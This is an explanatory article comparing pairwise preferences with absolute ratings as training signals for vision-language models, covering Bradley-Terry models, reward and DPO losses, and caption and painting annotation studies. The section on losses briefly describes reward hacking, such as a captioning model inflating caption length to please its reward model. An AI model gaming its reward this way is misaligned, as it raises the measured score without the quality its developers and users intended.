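# Learning from pairwise comparisons in multimodal models, and when comparisons work better than absolute labels

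## How comparisons and ratings become training signals

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text as input and produces text. It usually combines a vision encoder, a network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, with a language model that processes those numbers alongside the words of a prompt. Developers first train the model on large collections of images and text, then fine-tune it on judgments of its outputs. A judgment can be an absolute label, which rates one output on its own, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a mark of correct or incorrect. It can also be a relative judgment, which compares outputs, such as which of two captions better describes a photograph. Much of the fine-tuning of vision-language models now uses relative judgments, usually in the form of preference pairs, each of which contains two responses to the same input, one marked as chosen and the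 other as rejected.

Two tasks recur in this research. The first is judging how accurately and fully a caption describes its image, which researchers call image-caption alignment. A person or a model can do the judging. The second is judging visual reasoning, where a model answers a question that takes several steps of looking and inference, such as how many of the chairs around a table are empty. Someone can check the answer to a question like that, but the quality of a caption is a matter of degree because there is seldom one right wording.

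In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) imagine a video of a dog playing with a toy and two wrong captions for it, one about a cat playing with a toy and the other about a cat playing with a child. If each caption is labeled correct or incorrect, both are marked incorrect, and the labels don't show that the first is closer to the truth. A comparison records that the first caption is better, but not that it still names the wrong animal.

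### From choices to scores

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed the law of comparative judgment, which describes how to infer the values of items from people's choices between them. The law assumes that each item has a hidden value, and that a person comparing two items perceives their values with some random error and picks whichever seems larger. In the simplest version, Case V, the error in the perceived gap follows a bell curve with the same spread for every pair. The chance that item A beats item B then depends only on the gap between their values relative to that spread. A wins half the time if the values are equal, and 84 percent of the time if its value is higher by one standard deviation of the error. Disagreement between raters is useful because its frequency shows how far apart two items are.

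The Bradley-Terry model keeps the hidden scores and swaps the bell curve for a logistic curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, but Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it back to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. If the hidden scores of A and B are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

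In the Bradley-Terry model, two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. Hamilton and colleagues note that fitted Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models are usually very similar in practice. Machine learning researchers mostly use Bradley-Terry, the logistic version, which is easier to compute with.

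The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Captions with scores of 1 and 0 give the same 73 percent chance that the higher-scored caption is chosen as captions with scores of 101 and 100, so adding 100 to both scores has no observable effect on the choices.

The formula also assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. Real preferences need not follow this rule. Raters might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for brevity, and no set of single scores can reproduce all three preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that when the assumption fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, on a standard measure of distance between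 probability distributions. The scores are then a compromise between conflicting preferences, and a reader can't tell this from the scores alone.

### What comparisons leave open

Suppose raters compare three captions of one photograph with each other, and do the same with three captions of a second photograph, but never compare captions across the two. A Bradley-Terry fit might give scores of 2, 1 and 0 to each group. Adding 50 to every score in the second group would not change the predicted choice for any pair the raters compared, because those predictions depend only on the differences between scores within each group. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the best caption of the first photograph is better or worse than the worst caption of the second, or whether any of the six is accurate.

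Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, state the general condition in terms of a comparison graph, which has a dot for every item and a line between any two items that someone has compared. If the graph has disconnected parts, the scores are not identifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind would not determine them. In one of their experiments, people judged ages from photographs, but the chosen pairs did not form a connected graph, so the researchers had to leave that task out when they estimated scores.

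A single comparison across two images would connect their separate groups of captions, though only weakly. Shah and colleagues show that when only one compared pair links two dense clusters, the total squared error grows at least with the cube of the number of items, for a given number of comparisons. It grows only with the square when the comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. A common scale therefore needs a fair number of cross-image comparisons. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, where each judgment is whether one caption fits its image better than another caption fits a different image.

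Even a fully connected graph of comparisons leaves one constant free for the whole collection. Judging whether an item is good, rather than only better than another, therefore requires an anchor, which is an item or threshold with a fixed absolute value. Throwing out every caption below an acceptable standard requires an anchor, as does deciding whether a model should decline to answer, but picking the best of five captions for one image does not.

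### When raters use a scale differently

Ratings supply the zero point that comparisons lack, but only if raters agree on where it lies, and often they don't. Suppose two raters score two captions of the same image, A and B, and A is better. The strict rater uses only scores from 1 to 3, and the lenient rater uses only scores from 3 to 5.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Caption A (better) | 3 | 5 |
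| Caption B (worse) | 2 | 4 |

A strict rater might score item A 3 and item B 2, while a lenient rater scores them 5 and 4. Both would choose A in a direct comparison. But in a large labelling project, each rater sees only some of the items. If the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, A gets a 3 and B gets a 4, which reverses the order. Collecting more ratings doesn't fix this if the assignment stays uneven. If A gets eight strict ratings and two lenient ones, and B gets the reverse, A averages 3.4 and B averages 3.6.

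If every rater had scored both captions, the averages would have been 4 and 3, in the right order. The error therefore comes from combining different scales with uneven assignment. Part of the advantage of comparisons is that they require each rater to look at both items, though this takes more work.

Subtracting each rater's own average before pooling the scores works in the example, if each rater has scored enough other captions of similar quality. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, describe messier cases. For example, one reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9, and no constant shift corrects both. They also quote John Langford, who ran the reviewing for a large machine learning conference in 2012. He tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful."

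Wang and Shah prove that such scores can contain useful information beyond the ranking, although many researchers have concluded that only the ranking is worth keeping. In their basic setting, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has seen both items, so there are no rankings to use, and anyone relying on rankings can only guess at random. In the table above, always picking the item with the higher score does no better than guessing, because it fails when the strict rater scores A and succeeds when the lenient one does.

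Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the two scores. In one version, that probability is (1 + w)/2, where w is the gap divided by one plus the gap. When the strict rater has A, the scores are 3 and 4, so the gap is 1 and the rule picks the wrong caption 75 percent of the time. When the lenient rater has A, the scores are 5 and 2, so the gap is 3 and the rule picks the right caption 87.5 percent of the time. Averaged over the two assignments, it is right 56 percent of the time. The gain is small in this case, but the proof covers any pair of scales, even ones chosen by an adversary, as long as each reviewer gives higher scores to better items. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd work, which includes much caption labelling, because people who spend little time on each question often give scores that contradict their own rankings.

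### When a rating is worth more than a comparison

A simple argument holds that ratings are always at least as good as comparisons because they carry more information. A comparison yields at most one bit, while a five-point rating can yield up to 2.3 bits. Researchers can also turn ratings into comparisons by checking which number is larger, but they can't recover the ratings from the comparisons.

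Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the argument on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. The 2015 paper describes the same seven tasks but reports different figures for several of them, so the table gives both.

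| Task | Comparisons, 2014 | Converted ratings, 2014 | Comparisons, 2015 | Converted ratings, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 18% | 6% | 17% |
| Age from a photograph | 13% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of a tagline | 29% | 31% | 44% | 42% |
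| Relevance of an image to a search | 22% | 27% | 31% | 35% |

Taglines and image relevance had no right answer, so the figures for those tasks measure how often workers disagreed with each other. Direct comparisons had lower error in all seven tasks in the 2014 paper and in six of seven in the 2015 paper, and they were faster every time. Their advantage was modest in both papers on image relevance, the task closest to judging captions. The simple argument for ratings fails because it assumes that people compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. People evidently compare in some other way, which produces different noise.

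Lower noise per answer still leaves the question of which method gives better scores after many answers. Shah and colleagues answer with a theorem in their 2014 paper. Suppose there are d items and n judgments spread evenly over them. With ratings, each item gets n/d of them, and averaging leaves an expected squared error per item of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one rating. A thousand ratings of 100 captions, with noise of one point, leave an error of 0.1. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise $\sigma_o$, the error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between two bounds:

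$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

If all scores lie between −B and B, κ is the probability that an item scoring B beats one scoring −B, multiplied by the probability that it loses. When the outcome is nearly certain, κ is close to zero and the bounds are further apart, because such a comparison reveals little about the size of the gap between the two scores.

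Both errors shrink with n and grow with d in the same way, so the number of items and the number of judgments don't affect which method is more accurate. Comparisons are guaranteed to have the smaller error when $\sigma_c^2$ is larger than $(5/\kappa^2)\,\sigma_o^2$. Ratings are guaranteed to have the smaller error when their noise is low enough, specifically when $\sigma_c^2$ is smaller than $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2$.

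These guarantees are very loose, however. With B and $\sigma_o$ both equal to 1, κ is about 0.022. Comparisons are then guaranteed to do better only if ratings are about 100 times as noisy, and ratings are guaranteed to do better only if their noise is below about 1/237 of the noise in comparisons. Any realistic labelling project falls in between, where the theorem does not establish which is better. The 2015 paper does not settle the exact boundary either. Shah and colleagues' practical advice still holds, which is to collect a few judgments of both kinds on items with known answers, measure the noise, and choose on that basis.

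For three of the tasks, they also estimated scores from five workers' answers at a time. On distances between cities, comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings (0.168 against 0.330). On spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answer had been almost equally noisy, the errors were about the same (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for ratings). But comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, so there is more reason to collect them for ranking items than for estimating scores.

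Some recent work combines ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose score marks the line between favourable and unfavourable. The model learns that score from the data along with the others, so both kinds of judgment contribute to one scale. On synthetic data with a fixed budget, a mixture beat either kind alone when accuracy among the top items mattered most and an algorithm picked which of those items to compare. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly starts with cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings for a rough sort, then gradually shifts to comparisons among the contenders. Ratings are least informative among the top items, where many share the maximum score.

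### From labels to a loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from the label and that the training procedure pushes down. The usual first product is a reward model, which predicts how good a response is and then serves to train or select the outputs of another model. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained reward models on both kinds of label, in an experiment with text only. For ratings they used a regression loss:

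$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sigma(f(x, y)) - a\right)^2\right]$$

Here x is the input, which for a vision-language model would include the image, and y is the response. The reward model f outputs a single number, which σ, the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, maps to a value between 0 and 1. The label a is the human or AI rating, rescaled from 1 to 7 into the same range, so a 4 becomes 0.5 if the steps are even. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss penalizes predictions both above and below the label, so a strict rater's 3 pulls the prediction down even when the rater meant it as praise.

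For comparisons the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(g(x, y_a) - g(x, y_b)\right)\right]$$

The response $y_a$ is the one the rater preferred, $y_b$ is the other, and g is the reward model. If g scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69. If g scores the preferred response 1 higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if g scores it 1 lower, the loss rises to 1.31. The formula doesn't cover ties, and Bansal and colleagues dropped them. Minni and colleagues use a similar loss, the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the preferred item leads by at least 1, so the pair no longer changes the model.

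The model g is still a pointwise reward model because it scores one output at a time, even though its training data come in pairs. A pairwise reward model takes both outputs as input and predicts which is better, so its predictions don't have to fit a single scale, but it can become biased towards whichever output comes first. Training with either kind can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without an improvement in the quality it is meant to represent. For example, a captioning model may learn to write longer captions because its reward model favours length.

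Ratings are easy to convert into preference pairs, but the resulting pairs often differ from those collected by asking raters to compare responses directly. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons independently for the same responses, and the two methods disagreed in about 60 percent of cases, both for human raters and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the human disagreements involved a tie. In 45 percent of all human cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while in only 14 percent the methods named opposite winners. Still, when both methods named a winner, they disagreed about which response won roughly a third of the time.

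The difference also appears in the trained system. Bansal and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model, and human raters judged the picks against responses from a stronger reference model. When the raters compared responses directly, training on comparisons raised the share of wins by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When the raters scored responses instead, training on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and training on ratings by 5. Each kind of training looked better when the evaluation used the same kind of feedback, so a win-rate evaluation of a model trained on comparisons deserves some suspicion.

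Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It starts from the aim of earning a high reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model as it was before this round of training. The ideal solution to that problem ties reward and probability together:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more probable the ideal model $\pi^*$ makes it than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The number β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. The last term, with Z(x), is a constant that depends on the input alone. It is hard to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the constant cancels. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in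 place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen caption and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to 0.51 with β at 0.3, the value Blume and colleagues use.

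The free constant of pairwise comparisons matters in training because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two captions' probabilities. If training halves the probability of the chosen caption and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the ratio quadruples and the loss falls, even though the good caption has become less likely. Blume and colleagues add a small ordinary language-modelling loss to keep generation from collapsing. They also use the Plackett-Luce model to extend the formula from pairs to whole rankings. The order of their captions is known without human ratings because a language model produced each caption by inserting an error into the previous one.

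Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes the other way about it, taking absolute rewards and making them relative. For each prompt the model produces a group of G outputs, and a reward model or an automatic check gives each output a reward $r_i$. The advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. For example, if a model answers a question about an image four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

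Adding 100 to all four rewards would leave these numbers unchanged, just as in the Bradley-Terry formula. But the absolute label still affects training. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards are equal, so in practice every advantage is zero and training favours none of them. A rater who has to choose between two wrong answers will still pick one, and DPO will train the model towards it.

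## Captions rated and captions compared: an experiment on one dataset

Minni and colleagues trained the same network on the same captions, once with ratings and once with comparisons, to find out how much a model loses by learning from comparisons alone. They also timed eight people rating and comparing captions. For comparisons to be worth using, a model has to learn nearly as well from them as from ratings, and people have to produce them faster or more reliably.

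### Ratings collected through a game

Caption datasets more often contain ratings than comparisons. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (Maeda, Kurita and colleagues, 2024) tested a caption metric on four datasets, three of which contain ratings. The fourth, Pascal-50S, contains choices between captions, but its annotators chose the caption that was closer to a reference caption. Minni and colleagues also started from ratings, using the Validated Image Caption Rating dataset (VICR), which has 68,217 ratings of 15,646 image-caption pairs. Each of these pairs is one image with one caption, not a preference pair.

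Narins, Scott and colleagues, in *Validated Image Caption Rating Dataset*, collected the ratings from 113 people. Each item has three to seven ratings, with an average of 4.4. Some captions came from people and some from captioning systems, and the researchers deliberately paired others with the wrong image so that the dataset would cover the whole range of quality. They also included 2,350 items, 15 percent of VICR, that raters in an older dataset had unanimously given the lowest score. Almost any decent caption is clearly better than these.

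The scale has five defined levels. A caption gets a 1 if it gives the wrong idea of what is happening, a 3 if it names the relevant objects but not where they are, and a 5 if it also interprets the setting or event. Raters first worked through ten examples with expert answers and explanations. They then played a game in which they earned points for predicting the consensus of earlier players, which they saw after each rating. For the first players, the consensus included two model predictions, which were later replaced by human ratings. In a trial with 132 students, 103 became skilled enough to have at least an even chance of rating every test caption within one point of the reference.

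VICR is an unusually favourable setting for ratings. The main argument for comparisons is that raters use scales differently, and Narins and colleagues had reduced that problem by teaching all raters the same scale and rewarding agreement.

### One network, two losses

Both of Minni and colleagues' models begin with ViLBERT, a network from 2019 that processes images and text together. It turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, which the researchers join into one list, $x$. A small network with three layers, $f$, then converts $x$ into a single score. The model trained on ratings minimizes the squared error

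$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rating}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

where $y_i$ is the average human rating of item i. The model trained on comparisons uses the same network $f$ for both items and minimizes the hinge loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - O_{ij}\left(f(x_i) - f(x_j)\right)\right)$$

where $O_{ij}$ is 1 if item i is the better match and −1 if item j is. One comparison in the paper sets a caption about a man in front of a brick wall, with an average rating of 4.25, against a caption about a laptop and some computers, with an average of 1.0. If the network scores them 2.0 and 1.4, the better item leads by 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.6.

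For two items with average ratings of 3.25 and 3.0, the loss would reach zero once the better item's score led by at least 1, the same target as for a pair with ratings further apart. Training therefore pushes the comparison model to order items correctly, but not to space their scores in proportion to quality.

The researchers held out a fifth of the data for testing and repeated each training run five times. The label counts in the table include validation labels.

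| Training labels | Number of labels | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Same-image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | 12,485 | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.811 | 0.857 |
| Comparisons between any two items | 12,485 | 0.874 | 0.880 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Comparisons between captions of one image | 6,139 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.848 |

The three correlations compare the model's scores with the average human ratings. Pearson's measures how closely the two follow a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's consider only the order. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.8 would mean that the model put 90 percent of all possible pairs in the right order. (The paper's abstract gives 0.812 and 0.804 in place of 0.811 and 0.800, and an earlier version, with other encoders, had lower figures.)

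The comparison model scores 0.034 lower on Pearson's correlation but only about 0.01 lower on the other two, as one would expect from a loss that ignores spacing. Minni and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant with very large effect sizes. But the five runs within each condition vary by only 0.001 or 0.002 on Kendall's correlation, so even a tiny difference would be significant. This variation reflects only the randomness of training, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with other captions or raters.

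The gap is also small compared with the effect of ordinary tuning. Narins and colleagues had reached a Kendall correlation of 0.758 with almost the same network. Minni and colleagues reached 0.811 after changing the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). If the two papers compute the correlation the same way, these settings made about five times as much difference as the choice between ratings and comparisons.

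### Captions of the same image

The last column of the table covers a narrower task, choosing the better of two captions for the same image. In one example, a caption that mentions a fire hydrant with a blue jacket on top has an average rating of 4.2, and one that mentions a blue umbrella next to a fence has 2.8. The test set has 1,701 such comparisons, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

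All three models get about 85 percent right. The best of them gets only about 15 more test pairs right than the one trained only on same-image comparisons, and the same-image model needed half as many labels. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone who wants to pick the best caption for each image.

However, the same model might fail at ranking captions across images, because its training never compares captions of different images. The network applies the same weights to every image, which may keep scores roughly comparable across images, but the loss doesn't require this. Minni and colleagues report only same-image accuracy for this model, so the size of the problem is unknown.

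### Comparisons made from averaged ratings

The researchers derived all the comparisons in the training experiment from average ratings. They took two items at random and marked the one with the higher average as better. With 4.4 ratings per item, each comparison rests on nearly nine human judgments. A comparison collected directly would usually rest on one person's choice and would be wrong more often, especially when the two captions are close in quality.

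The 12,485 average ratings and the 12,485 comparisons both come from the same pool of about 54,000 individual ratings, so the experiment compares two ways of presenting those ratings to a network. A test of annotation cost would instead have to give each method the same number of human answers or paid hours.

Minni and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The comparison model did best with 7,491 comparisons, reaching a Kendall correlation of 0.802, and they suggest that annotators could stop there. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.800, with all 62,425 comparisons, and the rating model also levelled off early, at 0.807 with 7,491 ratings against a best of 0.811. Both models had more labels than they needed. The extra comparisons also contained no new human judgments, because the researchers generated them from the same averages, whereas new comparisons made by people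 would add information.

The method also put comparisons at a disadvantage. With random sampling, about 14 percent of the training items never appear in a comparison, while the rating model was trained on all of them. The test also used ratings as its standard, and Bansal and colleagues found in their text experiment that each kind of training looks better when the evaluation uses the same kind of feedback. So scoring only 0.011 lower on Kendall's correlation is a good result for comparisons, as long as their labels are as clean as these were.

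### Eight people and thirty questions

The human study was meant to show that people find comparisons easier. Eight participants each answered ten questions in each of three tasks: rating one caption from 1 to 5, choosing which of two captions for different images better fits its image, and choosing the better of two captions for the same image.

| | Rating | Cross-image comparison | Same-image comparison |
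|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 10.16 | 9.45 | 9.52 |
| Agreement between participants | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Agreement with VICR's order | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Comparisons were about 7 percent faster on average, but the participants varied a lot. Five of the eight were faster at cross-image comparisons than at ratings, and four were faster at same-image comparisons. One person took 18 seconds per rating. Without that person, the three averages are 9.03, 8.86 and 9.11 seconds, which leaves no real difference. Paired t-tests on all eight give p-values of about 0.47 and 0.58, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

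The current version of the paper reports that comparisons were not significantly faster, but it still counts the hypothesis that they are faster as supported. It argues that a comparison requires reading two captions, so the decision itself must take less time. That may well be true, but annotators are also paid for the time they spend reading, and for captions the extra reading seems to cancel out the time saved by the easier decision.

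To compare agreement on ratings with agreement on comparisons, the researchers converted each person's ten ratings into ordered pairs, dropped the ties, and counted how often two people ordered a pair the same way. Participants agreed on 85 percent of the pairs derived from ratings, 95 percent of cross-image comparisons and 90 percent of same-image comparisons.

The cross-image questions were easier, though. Their two captions were 2.57 points apart on average in VICR's ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Most people will agree that a caption with an average of 4.5 fits its image better than one with an average of 2. In the same-image task, the average gap was 1.16 points. The ten rated captions form 45 possible pairs, with an average gap of 1.39 points.

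The paper prints every participant's ratings, so a reader can repeat the calculation on pairs of similar difficulty. The smallest gap in the cross-image task was 1.9 points, and 14 pairs of rated captions are at least that far apart, with an average gap of 2.64. On those pairs the participants' ratings agree 94 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for direct comparisons, so the apparent advantage of cross-image comparisons nearly disappears. However, the sample is small, and 13 of the 14 pairs involve one of the two best captions.

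The case for same-image comparisons is stronger, because they produced more agreement than the ratings did even though their average gap was slightly smaller. Removing ties also favoured the ratings, because it took out some of the closest calls, while people in the comparison tasks had to choose every time. Still, the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.90 comes from very few answers. The eight participants gave 80 answers in each comparison task. In the same-image task, only four answers went against VICR's order, each from a different person on a different question. In the cross-image task, only two did, both from the same person.

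Participants disagreed considerably in their ratings. On one caption with a VICR average of 2.75, six participants gave a 1 or a 2 and the other two gave a 5. The average correlation between two participants' ratings was 0.65, but the correlation between the group's average ratings and VICR's was 0.93. In this small sample, averaging eight people's ratings removed most of the individual noise but took eight times the work.

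### How many comparisons a rating is worth

Ratings and comparisons give different amounts of information, so time per answer is an incomplete measure of efficiency. Ten ratings can imply up to 45 ordered pairs, though ties reduce the number, while ten comparisons give ten. One participant rated seven of the ten captions 1 and the other three 5, which gave only 21 ordered pairs. The others had between 29 and 38, and the average was about 33. Ten ratings took a participant about 102 seconds on average, so each ordered pair took about 3 seconds, while a direct comparison took more than 9.

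This overstates the advantage of ratings, since the 33 pairs are not independent. They come from only ten numbers, and a single careless rating can misplace a caption relative to the nine others. A fairer test is how long it takes to put the ten captions in order. Even if a person never makes a mistake and an algorithm picks each pair to compare, sorting ten items can take 22 comparisons, because there are about 3.6 million possible orders and each answer can at best halve the remaining orders. At 9.45 seconds each, that is about 208 seconds, twice as long as the ratings. The comparisons would separate captions that the ratings leave tied, which may or may not be worth the extra time.

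The caption study provides stronger evidence about training than about annotation. A network can learn to rank captions almost as well from clean comparisons as from the ratings used to derive them, and same-image comparisons are enough for choosing between captions of one image. The human data are consistent with somewhat better agreement on same-image comparisons, but they don't show that comparisons save time. A stronger test would train one model on people's actual choices and another on ratings that took the same number of hours to collect.

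### The same comparison with paintings

Minni and colleagues argue that comparisons save more time when the judgment is harder, and they cite a study from the same department, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026). In that study, seven people judged paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them. Each person rated ten paintings from 1 to 10 and made ten comparisons. The researchers excluded people who gave constant answers, which left five participants. A comparison took 10.71 seconds on average, about 60 percent less than the 27.28 seconds for a rating.

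A large difference in time is plausible here, because people don't have to read a painting, but deciding whether its beauty deserves a 6 or a 7 can take a while. The saving depends on how many comparisons each painting needs. Bethi and colleagues estimate that 5,000 ratings, five for each of 1,000 paintings, would take 38 hours. They estimate 15 hours for 5,000 comparisons and about 30 hours for 10,000, which would save only 21 percent. In their training experiment, which also made its comparisons from ratings, the comparison model did worse than the rating model on all four kinds of judgment. With ten comparisons per painting, it came within 5 to 10 percent on representational paintings, those with recognizable scenes.

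The participants also agreed less when they compared. The agreement figures below are averages over the ten possible pairings of the five participants, from the paper's tables. (Some of the figures in its text don't match those tables.)

| Judgment | Seconds per rating | Seconds per comparison | Agreement, pairs from ratings | Agreement, direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, beauty | 25.32 | 13.89 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
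| Abstract, liking | 25.32 | 13.89 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Representational, beauty | 29.23 | 7.53 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Representational, liking | 29.23 | 7.53 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Dropping the ties again helps the ratings, and nobody matched the pairs for difficulty, but 0.44 is still very low. When five people choose between two paintings, agreement can't fall below 0.4, the value for a three-to-two split, and random choices would average 0.5. An average of 0.44 over five questions means that four of the questions split the group three to two. Perhaps the paintings in those pairs were equally attractive, or the participants had different tastes. But people also made these comparisons fastest, in 7.53 seconds, so some of the time saved may have come from looking less carefully.

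## Experts who rated and compared the same paintings

In Bethi and colleagues' study, people compared paintings faster than they rated them but agreed less when comparing, and five participants were too few to show why. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, gave a similar task to specialists, who agreed more when comparing. Fifteen researchers from fine-arts academies rated 150 traditional Chinese paintings, then compared them in pairs. Because the same people rated and compared the same paintings, differences between the two kinds of judgment in the resulting dataset, PPaint, can't come from different raters or images.

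The paintings fall into three categories, flower-and-bird, landscape and figure, with 50 in each. A panel of five experts judged each category on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception (the mood or poetic idea of a painting) and overall quality. Each expert rated every painting on each dimension with a whole number from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,750 ratings. After a two-day break, the experts compared pairs of paintings from their category, choosing the better one or a tie on each dimension. Each panel judged 612 pairs, for a total of 45,900 comparisons across the three panels. The experts made these comparisons directly, whereas those in Minni and colleagues' training experiment were derived from ratings.

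Zhao and colleagues had the experts study reference paintings for every score beforehand and let them look at the paintings again while rating. Even so, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert used the extreme scores, 1 and 5, 10 percent of the time, while another used them 81 percent of the time.

### Four measures of agreement

The table gives averages over the 15 combinations of category and dimension. For the comparisons, Zhao and colleagues first turned each expert's choices into a ranking of the 50 paintings.

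| Measure | Comparisons | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Split-half Spearman correlation | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Triplet separation | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Pairwise accuracy against the consensus | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Kendall's W is 1 when all five experts produce the same ranking, and it averages 0.2 when the five rankings are unrelated. The two W values in the table correspond to an average Spearman correlation between two experts of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. The split-half measure repeatedly divides the panel into two groups and correlates their rankings. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of paintings that an expert's ranking puts in the same order as the panel's consensus.

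These three measures show how consistent the experts were, but a panel can be consistent and still share a bias. The fourth measure, triplet separation, comes closer to an outside standard. The experts had sorted the paintings into high, medium and low quality in a discussion. Triplet separation is how often a ranking correctly orders three paintings, one from each tier. The comparisons also did better than the ratings on this measure, but by the smallest relative margin of the four.

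Comparisons had the higher Kendall's W in 14 of the 15 combinations. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, where the criteria are vaguest, and smallest for coloration. The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. On Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, agreement between two experts was nearly the same when comparing (0.552) as when rating (0.532). A likely reason is that measures of rank agreement treat ties differently, and an expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores leaves 225 of the 1,225 possible pairs tied. Some of the advantage of comparisons may therefore come from finer resolution, which a 10-point or 100-point scale could also provide.

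### Twelve comparisons for every rating

On each dimension, an expert rated a painting once but saw it in about 24 pairs. A careless comparison affects a painting's place in the expert's ranking less than a careless rating does, because the other comparisons can offset it. The higher agreement for comparisons could therefore come from the larger number of judgments per painting rather than the kind of judgment.

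Zhao and colleagues argue that two controls in their appendix rule this out. In the first, they converted each expert's ratings into a win, loss or tie on the same 612 pairs and measured how often the five experts agreed. All five agreed on 42.4 percent of pairs when comparing and 28.7 percent when rating. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations.

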